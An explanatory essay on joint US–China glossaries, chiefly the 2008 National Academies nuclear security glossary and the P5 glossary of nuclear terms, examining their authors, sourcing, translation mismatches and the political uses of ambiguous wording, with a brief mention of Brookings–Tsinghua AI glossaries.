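# Joint US–China glossaries, from nuclear security to AI safety

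## What a joint glossary is and why American and Chinese experts write them

A joint glossary is a document in which two sides agree on how to express each term in both languages and, for the harder terms, on what the term means. American and Chinese scientists published one on nuclear security in 2008. The governments of the five recognized nuclear powers later issued their own, and since 2024 another group of American and Chinese experts has written paired glossaries on artificial intelligence. All of these texts address the problem that a correct translation can still mislead.

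The English term "active defense" and the Chinese term 积极防御 (*jiji fangyu*) match almost word for word, and each is a correct translation of the other, but the two countries use them differently. In Chinese usage, the term names the country's overall military strategy, in which China stands on self-defense and strikes only after an enemy has struck. In US usage, it names limited offensive action and counterattacks to deny an enemy a contested area or position. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) records both senses. An American officer who hears a Chinese general promise "active defense" and assumes the US meaning misses a statement about when China would fight. A Chinese reader could make the opposite error and mistake a tactic in an American field manual for a national strategy. Physics Today's report on the glossary's launch, *US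 and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008), listed "active defense" among the terms that need precise definition, both for negotiating treaties and for interpreting another country's military posture.

By the time of the 2008 National Academies glossary, the American and Chinese scientists had been talking for almost 20 years, with interpreters and bilingual members. Ming-Shih Lu and Tian Dongfeng, who chaired the American and Chinese teams, wrote in the preface that they still kept running into differing interpretations of terms, on top of the ordinary trouble of translation. They wanted speakers of the two languages to agree on what the relevant terms mean. Where agreement wasn't possible, they wanted each side to at least understand the other's usage and know that the bare term may be ambiguous. By that standard, a glossary can succeed on a term even if the two sides never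 agree on its meaning.

### Who the authors are, and how close they stand to their governments

Diplomats and scholars call meetings of this kind Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from two countries who do not speak for their governments. Track I is official diplomacy. A participant in Track II can suggest a definition, or admit to having misread a word for years, without any government having to defend the remark afterward. The drawback is that governments have no obligation to act on the result.

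The American partner in the nuclear glossary was CISAC, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Academy is a private, nonprofit society of scholars, but its charter from Congress requires it to advise the federal government on scientific and technical matters. According to the National Academies' project description, the money for the glossary came from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear warheads. The American team was mostly academic or retired: a Harvard political scientist, a Berkeley geophysicist, a physicist emeritus from IBM, and two men who had left national laboratories.

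Its Chinese counterpart was the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control (CSGAC). CSGAC formally belongs to the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, which describes itself as China's largest non-governmental peace association, but the list of names in the National Academies volume suggests close ties to the state. Eight of the ten members of the Chinese team worked at the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, or at the Beijing Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics, a research institute tied to it. The head of the Chinese review committee, Qian Shaojun, was a senior researcher in the General Armament Department of the People's Liberation Army. The Chinese publisher, Atomic Energy Press, answers to the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation.

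The AI glossaries come from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and CISS, the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Their dialogue on AI in national security began around 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the organizers' own account, says that two private donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue and that it met in neutral countries. The organizers kept it quiet, partly so that the two governments could gain the confidence to take up the same questions officially. CISS is closer to the state than a private think tank would be, because Tsinghua is a public university and the center's founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister. But CISS is further from the people who build and command weapons than CSGAC was.

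So "unofficial" describes the role in which these people speak, and readers can infer little from it about where they work. Closeness to government is arguably an advantage for a glossary. Americans wanted to know what Chinese weapons scientists and officers mean by a term, and independent Chinese humanities scholars, however candid, could not have told them with much authority. But that closeness also makes it hard to tell whether a Chinese definition reports how people use a word or repeats the approved phrase. Both teams behind the 2008 glossary preferred to take definitions from international and governmental documents where they could, so the same doubt applies to the American side, though less strongly.

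### What each kind of text commits its authors to

The compiler of a bilingual dictionary claims only that a translator may put one term for the other. The CJK Dictionary Institute's *CJKI Glossary of Nuclear Terms*, a commercial product for translators, pairs more than 31,840 nuclear terms in Chinese and English, about thirty times as many as the 2008 glossary. Nobody in either country's nuclear establishment has agreed to its entries, and it would list a pair such as "active defense" and 积极防御 without comment.

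Adding definitions does not by itself change this, because commitment depends on who agrees to the wording and in what capacity. The organizers of the 2016 Nuclear Security Summit, a meeting of government leaders, gave reporters a list of definitions, *Commonly Used Terms* (2016), with a notice that the definitions did not represent the official views of any government or agency involved.

In a joint glossary, both sides put their names to one text, but what they commit to varies by entry. Most of the roughly 1,000 entries in the 2008 glossary only pair an English term with a Chinese one, such as "atomic bomb" with 原子弹. For these, the two teams vouch only for the match, much as a dictionary does, though specialists from both countries have checked it. The National Academies planned full definitions for only about 100 terms. A definition commits both teams to a shared account of what the term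 means, in both languages. That commitment binds the committees and their institutions by reputation, but it does not bind the US or Chinese government. The title pages carry the usual disclaimer that the views are not necessarily those of the agencies that funded the work.

A joint glossary is a stronger commitment when governments write it themselves. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the "P5", after their five permanent seats on the UN Security Council) did this in the *Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms*, or P5 glossary. A government that later uses a word differently can expect others to quote its own definition back to it. But even an official glossary contains only definitions, so a government that agrees to one has not promised to do anything about its weapons.

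Parallel glossaries require less agreement. Each side writes its own document defining the same list of terms, and neither has to accept the other's definitions. Brookings and CISS chose this form. When they met in Munich in February 2024 to discuss their first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", the two teams decided against a shared definition, which Brookings described as the lowest common denominator. They instead compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published. Two teams under pressure to sign a single sentence can nearly always find one vague enough, but it then hides the disagreement that a reader most needs to see. Parallel definitions avoid this problem, but the reader has to work out where the two definitions differ, and neither team has confirmed that it reads the other's definition correctly.

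The two forms can overlap. A joint glossary can print two national usages under one heading, as the 2008 glossary did with "active defense", and both teams then agree in writing that the usages differ. This agreement is modest, but parallel glossaries alone do not provide it.

A treaty definition creates legal duties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 defined an intermediate-range missile as a ground-launched missile with a range of more than 1,000 and up to 5,500 kilometers, and it required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy the missiles that met the definition. Negotiators argue over such definitions at length because the wording determines which weapons a country keeps. No US–Chinese glossary has had legal force, but a glossary can help negotiators find out, before bargaining starts, whether they disagree about weapons or only about what a word means.

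### Why governments sometimes want an unclear word

All this assumes that both sides would like to be understood, and governments do not always want that. When two states can settle nine points and not the tenth, they may write the tenth in words that each can read its own way. This is deliberate ambiguity. It lets them sign the other nine, and it lets each government tell its public that it gave nothing up. (Writers on Taiwan also use the phrase "strategic ambiguity", which, as Lee (2021), in *The One-China Policy*, explains, refers to Washington's refusal to say whether it would defend the island against an attack. That is silence about a future action. The ambiguity at issue here lies in the wording of a text.)

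The best-known example between the two countries is the joint communiqué that established diplomatic relations on January 1, 1979. In the English text, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is only one China and that Taiwan is part of it. Acknowledging a position means noting that someone holds it, but the Chinese text uses 承认 (*chengren*), which usually means to recognize or to admit.

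The difference is clearest with the two versions side by side, as the Chinese website Aisixiang (爱思想) prints them in *中华人民共和国和美利坚合众国关于建立外交关系的联合公报* (1979). The Chinese text uses 承认 three times. The two countries 承认 each other, the United States 承认 the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, and the United States 承认 the Chinese position on Taiwan. The English text uses "recognize" in the first two places and "acknowledge" in the third, so only English readers see that Washington used a weaker word for Taiwan.

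The earlier Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 had kept the distinction in Chinese by translating "acknowledges" as 认识到 (*renshidao*), "to be aware of". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Beijing's "One China Principle" and the U.S. "One China Policy"* (2026), calls the later change to 承认 a deliberate mistranslation by Beijing. The commission advises Congress and is critical of China, and "mistranslation" seems too strong. 承认 can mean "acknowledge", and in both languages the object of the verb is "the Chinese position", not the claim itself that Taiwan belongs to China. But 承认 suggests agreement more than "acknowledges" or the earlier 认识到 does.

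The American side apparently did not intend the mismatch. In *A translation problem in the Joint Communique* (1979), a memo written two days after the communiqué took effect, Michel Oksenberg, the China specialist on President Carter's National Security Council staff, reported that he and his White House colleagues had worked entirely from the English and never saw the Chinese version during the final negotiations. State Department historians add in notes to the memo that a diplomat at the US mission in Beijing noticed the word late on December 15, 1978, the day of the announcement. The mission did not alert Washington. Chinese officials had given assurances that the choice of word made no substantive difference, several dictionaries at the mission supported them, and the announcement was imminent. Lee writes that the Chinese negotiators "insisted" on 承认, which suggests an open argument,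 but the memo and its notes, which are based on the officials' own messages from those weeks, describe something closer to an oversight that the Americans then decided to accept.

They lived with it and prepared an answer in case anyone raised the matter. Oksenberg proposed to reply that both sides had worked from the English, that the United States had signed no document and expressed its view in English, and that Britain's communiqué with China also paired "acknowledge" with 承认. Washington still treats the English text as binding. The English sentence is deliberately ambiguous, so that the United States can report Beijing's claim without endorsing it. The gap between the two languages was accidental on the American side and perhaps deliberate on the Chinese side, and it has served both governments since. If they had insisted on one agreed definition in December 1978, they would have had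 to settle the status of Taiwan before they could exchange ambassadors. American policy on the question has stayed loose ever since. Kan (2013), in *China/Taiwan*, a report for Congress, found it "somewhat ambiguous and subject to different interpretations".

This limits what glossary writers can hope for, because governments will resist a definition that removes an ambiguity they rely on. But a glossary can still clear up misunderstandings that neither side has noticed, while leaving in place the ambiguities that both know about. Its writers can give two readings of a term and say whose they are, without asking either side to give up the one it prefers. In the preface to the National Academies volume, Lu and Tian were careful to offer it for activities "where unambiguous understanding is essential", which allows for activities where it is not.

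### The glossaries by date

- **2008:** CISAC and CSGAC publish the 2008 glossary, with about 1,000 nuclear security terms in English and Chinese.
- **2015:** The five nuclear powers present the first P5 glossary to the review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.
- **2022:** The same five governments issue a new edition of the P5 glossary.
- **2024:** The Brookings and CISS teams bring out the first of the Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries, on military uses of AI.
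- **2025:** The two teams add further AI terms.
- **2026:** The most recent Brookings–Tsinghua glossaries appear.

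## How the 2008 nuclear security glossary was made

In April 2006, CISAC and CSGAC concluded that writing an unclassified glossary of nuclear security terms together was feasible and would be valuable. Each side formed a working group, the two groups agreed on a framework, and CSGAC drew up the first list of terms.

The side that writes the first list of terms has some control over what a glossary covers. Both sides could propose terms, according to Lu and Tian's preface to the National Academies volume, so the Americans weren't limited to the Chinese selection. But the finished glossary has entries for "hegemonism", "comprehensive national power" and "new international political order", which are staples of Chinese foreign-policy writing. An American committee writing its own list would probably have left them out.

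The groups did much of the drafting by e-mail. They met in Beijing in September 2006 and again in March 2007, then exchanged several more rounds of e-mail, and experts in both countries reviewed the text. The two sides settled the terms, definitions and references at a joint meeting in November 2007. Lu and Tian's preface and the Chinese imprint are both dated April 2008. The imprint lists a first printing of 2,000 copies at 128 yuan each.

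The National Academies didn't release the glossary until November 20, 2008, Physics Today reported at the time. The magazine's follow-up, *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009), attributes two months of delay to the earthquake that struck Sichuan in May. The publishers were in Washington and Beijing, but the imprint names a printing works in Science City, a district of Mianyang in Sichuan, which probably explains why the earthquake delayed the book. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, where Tian worked, also has its headquarters in Mianyang. Two months is less than a third of the time between the April imprint and the November release, so other things must have delayed the book as well.

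### The teams, the money and the publishers

The American team had five members and the Chinese team ten. Lu, who had retired from Brookhaven National Laboratory, chaired the American team. The other members were Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb; Raymond Jeanloz, the chair of CISAC; Alvin Trivelpiece, formerly of Oak Ridge National Laboratory; and Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard, the team's only China scholar. Tian's team included Hu Side, a weapons designer who had once run the China Academy of Engineering Physics. The preface thanks Garwin and Hu as the leaders and technical guides of the whole effort.

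The group was well suited to translating technical terms such as "half-life" and "gas centrifuge", but less obviously suited to the vocabulary of strategy, where a word's meaning depends on how officers and diplomats use it. Neither team listed a serving officer or diplomat as a member. Johnston could supply some of the missing expertise on the American side, and the reviewers supplied more.

The Department of Energy provided its funding through a contract with the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy shares the copyright with the Chinese People's Association for Peace and Disarmament, CSGAC's parent body. The copyright notice requires permission from one "or" the other for publication, which, read literally, lets either reprint the book without asking its partner. The National Academies Press published the book in Washington, and Atomic Energy Press published it in Beijing.

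### What the reviewers did and didn't do

Six American and ten Chinese specialists reviewed the draft. The organizers wanted candid and critical comments, and kept both the comments and the draft confidential. They did not ask the reviewers to endorse the glossary, and did not show them the final version before its release. The reviewers are listed at the front of the book, but readers can infer only that they read a draft. Some may have objected to definitions that were kept anyway, but the published text doesn't indicate whether any did.

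The American reviewers made up for some of the team's narrowness. At least four of the six worked on China or East Asian security, among them Jing-dong Yuan, who directed the East Asia program at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, a graduate school in California. R. Stephen Berry of the University of Chicago oversaw the American review. His job was to make sure that the review was independent and that the authors carefully considered every comment.

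Qian Shaojun, the army researcher who headed the Chinese review, seems to have played a more active role. His fellow reviewers elected him, and he led them in examining and verifying the terms, "especially the terms with definition". This sounds more like an approval process than the American arrangement does.

The Chinese reviewers were also less independent of the people they were reviewing. Wei Guanggang was one of the two editors responsible for the book at Atomic Energy Press. Niu Qiang was secretary-general of the association that co-owns the copyright. Two others came from the weapons institutes that supplied most of the Chinese team. The American reviewers weren't fully independent either, since two worked at Monterey, which had helped compile an earlier dictionary that the teams used. The Chinese reviewers' ties matter less for a glossary, because outsiders couldn't have checked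 how people in the Chinese nuclear establishment use the words. Such ties would be a serious weakness in a study of whether a policy works.

### How the teams sorted the terms

The teams handled each term in one of three ways, depending on how likely it was to cause a misunderstanding. They easily agreed on translations for most terms and printed only the pair. They wrote a shared definition when a term had one meaning in one language but could correspond to several distinct things in the other. For example, "new thinking" could be any fresh idea in English, but in Chinese policy writing it still refers to the foreign policy of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Physics Today. Other terms have several meanings even within one language, because groups such as soldiers and diplomats use the same words for different things. The teams usually agreed on one translation for these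 terms and listed the meanings beneath it, as they did for "active defense".

The two sides chose which terms to define by considering whether American and Chinese specialists might misunderstand each other, without considering whether a layperson would understand the term. Both judged "second-generation nuclear weapon" clear enough to leave undefined, though few people outside the field could say what it is.

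The preface puts most terms in the plain-pair category but gives no figures. A rough estimate is possible from the first 13 pages of the English text, which run from "absorbed dose" to "countervalue strike" and contain 131 entries:

- 100 entries (76%) are bare pairs.
- 25 entries (19%) have a definition.
- 4 entries only point the reader to another term.
- 2 entries have explanatory notes but no definition. One of them is "active defense", the only entry in these pages that sets out the different senses of a term.

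These pages cover only part of the alphabet, so the proportions could be off by a fair amount for the book as a whole. The share of terms with several meanings is especially uncertain, since a single example can't support much of an estimate. It is probably a few percent at most. (Another example comes later in the alphabet: "nuclear weapon" needed four definitions.)

The total of "approximately 1000" terms also seems high. The book's subject index lists about 870. The index omits at least one term that appears in the text ("anti-ballistic-missile missile"), but extrapolating from the first 13 pages gives a similar total of about 850 entries for the 84 pages of English text. If 19% of 870 terms have definitions, the teams produced around 165 definitions, well above the 100 or so in the original plan.

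The overshoot probably happened in part because the teams didn't limit definitions to ambiguous words. The first pages define "anti-coercion alarm", a hidden warning device for guards, and describe at length a treaty on protecting nuclear material. Neither looks like a term that Americans and Chinese had been misunderstanding for 20 years. The teams may have included these definitions simply because good ones were available.

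### Why the teams borrowed their definitions

The teams ranked the sources they borrowed from, with international documents first, official government documents second, and reputable organizations or reference works third. The third group included the National Academy of Sciences itself and two Chinese works, the *Arms Control and Disarmament Handbook* and the nuclear energy volume of the *National Defense Science and Technology Dictionary*.

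Labels in the entries mark sources, explanations and cross-references. "From" means that the definition is identical to the one in the source, and "Modified from" means that the teams changed it. Both labels come with a reference number and often a page or section number. "Note" introduces an additional explanation, such as the one under "tag" that an active tag requires electrical power and a passive tag does not. "Refer to" points to another entry, as from "core of atomic bomb" to "pit". All 25 definitions in the first 13 pages come from existing sources, with 17 labelled "From" and 8 "Modified from".

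Borrowing a definition was easier than negotiating one. For example, "conversion time" is the time required to turn nuclear material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive device. The section number in the reference suggests that the teams took this definition from the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. If the two teams had drafted their own definition, they would have had to decide when the time begins and whether it ends when the parts are finished or when the bomb is assembled. Each might also have wondered what the other stood to gain from a longer or shorter time. With the IAEA's definition, they only had to decide whether they could accept it. Neither side had to give way to the other, and both countries already belonged to the agency that wrote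 it. The first 13 pages of the joint glossary contain four definitions from this source, all labeled "From".

Secrecy probably gave the weapons scientists another reason to borrow definitions. The glossary defines "canned subassembly", the American name for the second stage of a thermonuclear weapon, and mentions the fusion fuel and uranium inside. A bomb designer who writes such a sentence himself has to worry about revealing secrets, so it is safer for him to quote page 90 of a published book.

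Borrowed definitions still had to be translated, though. A source is normally in one language, so a definition labeled "From" can match it word for word in only one column, and the teams had to agree on a translation for the other. The entry for "compellence", the use of threats to make an adversary do something, quotes the American strategist Thomas Schelling. In the English column, the action stops "only if the opponent responds". In the Chinese column, the translators added "threatening" before "action" and, in parentheses, the word for "conciliatory" before "response". The additions are a reasonable interpretation of Schelling, but they make the Chinese definition more explicit than the English one. The columns for "containment strategy" differ slightly on a fact. The English column dates the American policy to the Cold War, and the Chinese column to the early Cold War. The entry is labeled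 "Modified from", but the label doesn't show what the teams modified, so a reader can't tell whether the difference was deliberate without finding the original.

A borrowed definition can also reflect its author's point of view. According to the description of the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, labeled "From", the 2005 revision accepted an amendment submitted by China that opposed any force or threat of force against peaceful nuclear facilities. This reads like a Chinese official account of a Chinese diplomatic success. It may well be accurate, but readers don't need it to understand what the convention is, and an American team drafting from scratch would very likely have left it out.

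The acknowledgments thank the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit, and the Monterey Institute for access to their 2002 work on a dictionary of nuclear terms. They also thank the editors of three Chinese works: the handbook and the dictionary volume already mentioned, and the *Chinese Military Encyclopedia*. They add that "many terms and definitions" in the glossary are quotations. So the sources that the teams ranked last supplied a good deal of the text. Together with CSGAC's first list, this suggests that the Chinese side provided much of the raw material for a project that the US government paid for.

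The teams still had to talk through the definitions they borrowed. Jeanloz told Physics Today that the process was "enormously useful" and that the discussions with the Chinese had given a richer understanding of the ambiguities in translation.

### What the book covers

The book has two halves. The English half lists the terms alphabetically, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The Chinese half puts Chinese on the left and sorts the terms by pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Roman letters, then by tone, then by the number and sequence of strokes. Every Chinese term comes with its pinyin, so an American who can't read the characters can try to pronounce it. Each half has its own index, abbreviations and references. According to the page ranges on the National Academies website, the main text is 84 pages long in the English half and 85 in the Chinese half.

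The index arranges the terms by subject in eight parts. The counts below are approximate.

| Part of the index | Terms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arms control and disarmament | 95 | 11% |
| Nuclear arms | 224 | 26% |
| Nuclear test ban | 71 | 8% |
| Ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 341 | 39% |
| Non-proliferation | 28 | 3% |
| Confidence-building measures | 13 | 1% |
| Verification of treaties | 63 | 7% |
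| Basic nuclear science | 37 | 4% |

The largest part is named after a proposed treaty that would ban making more fissile material for weapons. Fissile material is the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Governments had been discussing a ban since the 1990s, but the treaty didn't exist in 2008 and still doesn't. In this part, the teams put terms for IAEA safeguards, uranium enrichment, reprocessing and the bookkeeping that inspectors use to notice if material goes missing. Anyone negotiating or policing a ban would need these terms, and so would inspectors of ordinary nuclear power plants. Lu and Tian gave the spread of nuclear power and the growing role of international inspections as reasons for making the glossary.

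Nuclear strategy gets much less space. Its section, within the part on nuclear arms, has about 50 terms, or 6% of the index, including "deterrence", "no-first-use of nuclear weapons" and "active defense". These terms took more effort than their number suggests, since the teams could match the names of dozens of centrifuge parts in the time it took to discuss one strategic term. Still, most of the 2008 glossary is technical vocabulary, which fits the backgrounds of the people who wrote it.

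The index also shows how little treaty language the two countries had of their own. It lists eight agreements under nuclear arms control and disarmament, from the first strategic arms talks of the 1970s to the Moscow treaty of 2002, all between Washington and Moscow. American and Soviet officials also worked out many of the verification terms over years of bargaining, then used them at each other's missile bases and factories. These terms include "close-out inspection" and "perimeter portal continuous monitoring", which means keeping a permanent watch on the gates of a weapons plant. China took no part in those treaties, so its specialists were agreeing on Chinese names for inspections that no Chinese missile base had undergone.

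## The official glossary of the five nuclear powers

Three years after China's weapons scientists finished their glossary, its government began a similar one with four other governments. The five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers had been meeting since 2009 to discuss their duties under the treaty, which include pursuing disarmament. Diplomats call these meetings the P5 process. In 2011 the five set up a working group, led by China, to write a glossary of nuclear terms. An American official quoted in the Taipei Times' *China set to lead key talks on nuclear terms glossary* (2012) said China had never chaired a P5 group on nuclear issues before.

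China was an odd choice to lead work that Washington hoped would make the five more open. Analysts considered it the most secretive of them about its warheads, its stock of fissile material and its doctrine, meaning when and how it would use nuclear weapons. (The Arms Control Association, a Washington nonprofit, estimated at the time that China had about 240 warheads, compared with about 5,000 for the United States and 5,500 for Russia.) Rose Gottemoeller, then the acting US under secretary of state for arms control, told reporters that Washington had discussed doctrine with Moscow for more than 40 years but had not discussed it in anything like the same depth with Beijing. Stephen Rademaker, a State Department official under George W. Bush, said that China had long resisted talking about nuclear matters in any detail. He was sure Washington hoped the glossary would start those conversations.

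The Taipei Times article quotes no Chinese official, so China's motives are partly guesswork. Gottemoeller took the decision as a sign that China wanted more cooperation, which may be right. But the job also suited a secretive government, because China could help define "warhead" without revealing how many it had. The chair of a drafting group usually has some influence over which terms the group takes up. China also had specialists and reference works that it had already used for one bilingual glossary.

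### Two rounds of drafting

The working group met in Beijing for two days each September from 2012 to 2014. Six days is very little time for 227 terms in four languages, so the experts must have done most of the work between meetings. China Atomic Energy Press printed the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) in April 2015. China's mission to the United Nations then submitted it on behalf of all five governments to that spring's NPT review conference, with a *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015 from the Permanent Mission of China* (2015). The treaty's members hold these conferences about every five years to check whether everyone is keeping to it.

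At another P5 conference in Beijing in January 2019, the five agreed to a second phase. The group met three more times in Beijing that year and once in London in February 2020, and finished in 2021. On December 31, 2021, China submitted the new edition in a working paper from the P5 (2021), a single paragraph with a link to a file on the Chinese mission's website. The review conference, which the pandemic had delayed from 2020, met in August 2022.

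The new volume, the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022), is labelled "2022 Edition" but is a supplement to the 2015 volume. The phrase "60 new terms" in the English foreword could mean that the new volume contains 60 terms on top of the original 227, but the Chinese foreword gives 60 as the total, and the table of contents supports that. Anyone who wants the official definition of "nuclear weapon" still needs the 2015 volume. Together the two volumes have 287 terms.

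| | 2015 edition | 2022 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 227 | 60, all new |
| Languages | English, Chinese, French, Russian | the same four |
| Working group meetings | three in Beijing | three in Beijing, one in London |
| Chapters | six and an appendix | seven and an appendix |
| Terms under "strategic policy" | nuclear parity | de-target, nuclear declaratory policy, positive security assurances |

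The 227 terms of the first edition include 33 titles of treaties and agreements, which the group translated but didn't define. The chapter on non-proliferation, mostly about IAEA inspections and bookkeeping, takes up 103 of the 182 pages before the appendix. Arms control, strategy and weapons together take up ten pages and include 15 terms. The 2008 glossary is also mostly technical vocabulary, but the five governments' glossary is more technical.

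The second edition has a separate chapter on verification, which had been a section of the non-proliferation chapter. It also has more about how states build and dismantle bombs. New entries cover tritium and enriched lithium, which are used in thermonuclear weapons; warhead dismantlement, which includes separating the high explosives from the nuclear material; and the silos of intercontinental ballistic missiles. China had agreed on the definition of a silo, but outsiders had to use satellite images to count the new ones it was building. In 2021, the year the group finished its work, American analysts found hundreds.

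### Sources and disclaimers

Unlike the 2008 teams, the working group did not rank its sources in either foreword, and it credited borrowed definitions in only some chapters. Eight of the first 24 entries in the 2022 edition cite the source of their definition, either the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary or the export guidelines that the agency circulates for nuclear suppliers. All eight are in the chapters on nuclear materials and non-proliferation. The entries on strategy, weapons and test monitoring cite no source.

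The 2015 edition also borrows wording without labeling it. Its definition of "source material" follows the IAEA's founding statute, down to the clause that lets the agency's board add other materials "from time to time". The entries on missiles and launchers closely resemble definitions in the arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, so China's government has now agreed to some of the language of treaties it never joined. For example, the glossary defines a submarine-launched ballistic missile as a missile "of a type, any one of which has been contained in" or launched from a submarine. In a treaty that limits missiles, this wording prevents a government that has put one missile of a type into a submarine from claiming that the others of that type don't count.

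Agreeing to the glossary's language commits a government to very little. In both forewords, the five governments state that the glossary has no legal status and doesn't change the meaning of any term in an agreement, an international commitment or a national law. They add that the terms may mean something else in other contexts, and that the definitions don't commit any country, "legally or politically", to a position in talks on present or future agreements. A government can therefore point to the foreword if another country quotes a definition against it. The word "politically" matters most, because a glossary is clearly not a treaty, but diplomats do hold each other to political statements that have no legal force.

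### One definition or none

The working group decided by consensus, so any of the five could block an entry. The 2008 teams could print several senses of a disputed term under one heading. Their glossary (online as the National Academy of Sciences' *CISAC English Chinese Glossary*) gives three senses of "active defense": the Chinese one, the American one, and the interception of missiles or their warheads. The 2015 P5 glossary doesn't include the term.

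The glossary also lacks "deterrence", "no first use" and "strategic stability", although the five governments argue about all three. Of the five, only China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. A shared definition of "no first use" could have been short and neutral, but the governments would probably still have worried about what it implied. The one strategic term in the first edition is "nuclear parity", a condition in which the nuclear forces of two nations "are perceived to be" roughly equal in quantity, quality and effectiveness. In 2015 this could describe the United States and Russia, but almost no pairing of either with another country.

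The second edition moved a little closer to doctrine. "Nuclear declaratory policy" is any policy on nuclear forces that a state announces in public statements and documents. (The Russian text narrows this to policy on the *use* of nuclear forces.) The entry gives no examples, not even China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. "De-target" means not aiming missiles at any state's territory in peacetime. Washington and Beijing had announced in 1998 that they would not target each other. The third entry covers "positive security assurances", which are promises to help a non-nuclear member of the NPT if someone attacks or threatens it with nuclear weapons. All five powers have made such promises. The section has no matching entry for "negative security assurances", which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against such a state. Those are more contentious, since China offers one without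 conditions and the other four attach some.

Where the five did define a contested word, the definition tends to leave each of them free to act as before. Gottemoeller had said the aim was greater openness about all five countries' programs. The 2015 glossary defines transparency as a state's "voluntary disclosure" of information about its security policies, on the principle of "undiminished security for all". Under this definition, China could still refuse to publish the size of its arsenal on the ground that doing so would make it less secure. Similarly, the host of a "reciprocal visit" to a nuclear site decides how much the visitors see.

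The P5 Working Group's text defines "nuclear disarmament" as the process leading to a world without nuclear weapons, and "any measure contributing" to that goal. The term may also refer to the final state in which the weapons are gone. The first sense is more convenient for governments that still have the weapons, because the process can continue indefinitely. The entry sets no deadline and doesn't require the number of warheads to fall each year.

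The governments did agree on a single definition of "nuclear weapon", for which the 2008 teams had needed four. It is a weapon that causes an explosion and massive damage through the sudden release of energy from self-sustaining fission, fusion or both. The Chinese column also includes 杀伤 (*shashang*), killing and wounding, where the English has only "damage and destruction".

The two glossaries also describe the inside of a thermonuclear weapon differently. The 2008 entry on the "canned subassembly" names the materials in the second stage. The 2015 entry on the "secondary stage" says only that this stage is physically separate from the first and that the first stage's explosion sets it off. This better explains how the weapon works but leaves out the materials. Perhaps the governments were more cautious than the scientists, or perhaps they wanted a definition that would fit every design.

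The P5 glossary handles basic terms better than the 2008 glossary, which only matches "chain reaction" with 链式反应. The P5 glossary explains that neutrons from one fission cause further fissions, and that the reaction sustains itself when each fission leads on average to one more. Specialists hardly needed this explanation, but the five governments also intended the glossary for discussions with states that have no nuclear weapons, some of which have few specialists.

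### Where the four languages differ

Working in four languages gave the group more chances to notice hidden differences in meaning, but also to make mistakes. One English word may need two in Chinese. "Enrichment", for example, can mean the share of certain isotopes in uranium or the process of raising that share, and the Chinese entry has a separate word for each, 浓缩度 and 浓缩.

"Safety" and "security" were harder to translate. Nuclear specialists use "safety" for preventing accidents and "security" for preventing theft and sabotage, but the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both. The working group kept *anquan* for safety and used 安保 (*anbao*) for security, so the chapter on nuclear safety and security is 核安全与安保. The Russian word *bezopasnost* also covers both, so the Russian text uses "physical nuclear safety" for security. The Chinese distinction applies only to nuclear sites and materials.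 In the entry on reciprocal visits, "national security" is 国家安全, which uses *anquan*. A Chinese reader therefore has to know whether a sentence is about a power plant or a country before choosing the English word for *anquan*.

Some of the mismatches are plain errors. In the English entry on "spontaneous fission", in which a heavy nucleus splits without an outside trigger, the process is otherwise the same as fission caused by a neutron, but in the Russian entry it is completely different. In the entry on seismic monitoring, explosions produce "shock waves" in English but "aftershocks" in Russian. Physicists will not be misled for long, but five governments approved these texts, and the foreword doesn't specify which language prevails when they conflict.

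In the English, Chinese and Russian texts, "nuclear stockpile stewardship" is a term for any country's scientific work to keep its warheads reliable without test explosions. The French heading makes it the name of an American program, although the definition beneath it still refers to the weapons of "a country". This difference may be deliberate, as France maintains its own warheads without testing and may not have wanted an American label for that work.

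### Did the 2008 glossary lead to this one?

The National Academies write on their page about the 2008 project that the joint effort "led to" the P5 glossary, but they offer no evidence there, and an institution has reason to credit its own project with such a result. The claim is still plausible, because China took the lead on an official glossary three years after Chinese scientists with close ties to the state had published one. The US Department of Energy had paid for that earlier work.

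Neither foreword in the P5 volumes mentions the 2008 glossary or names any member of the working group, so readers can't check whether the same people worked on both glossaries. The American officials quoted in the 2012 news report don't mention the earlier glossary either, but an omission from one news story is weak evidence.

The publisher is a better clue, but still weak evidence of who wrote either text. Atomic Energy Press in Beijing, named on the National Academies title page, is very probably the same publisher as the China Atomic Energy Press that printed the P5 glossary, but it is the natural choice in Beijing for any book of nuclear terms.

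The two books also cover their subjects in a similar order. Both begin with arms control, continue through weapons, test bans, the production of nuclear material and non-proliferation, and end with basic nuclear science. The P5 group could have consulted the 2008 book. Both groups could also have followed an older Chinese handbook, or arrived separately at an order that arms control specialists anywhere might choose.

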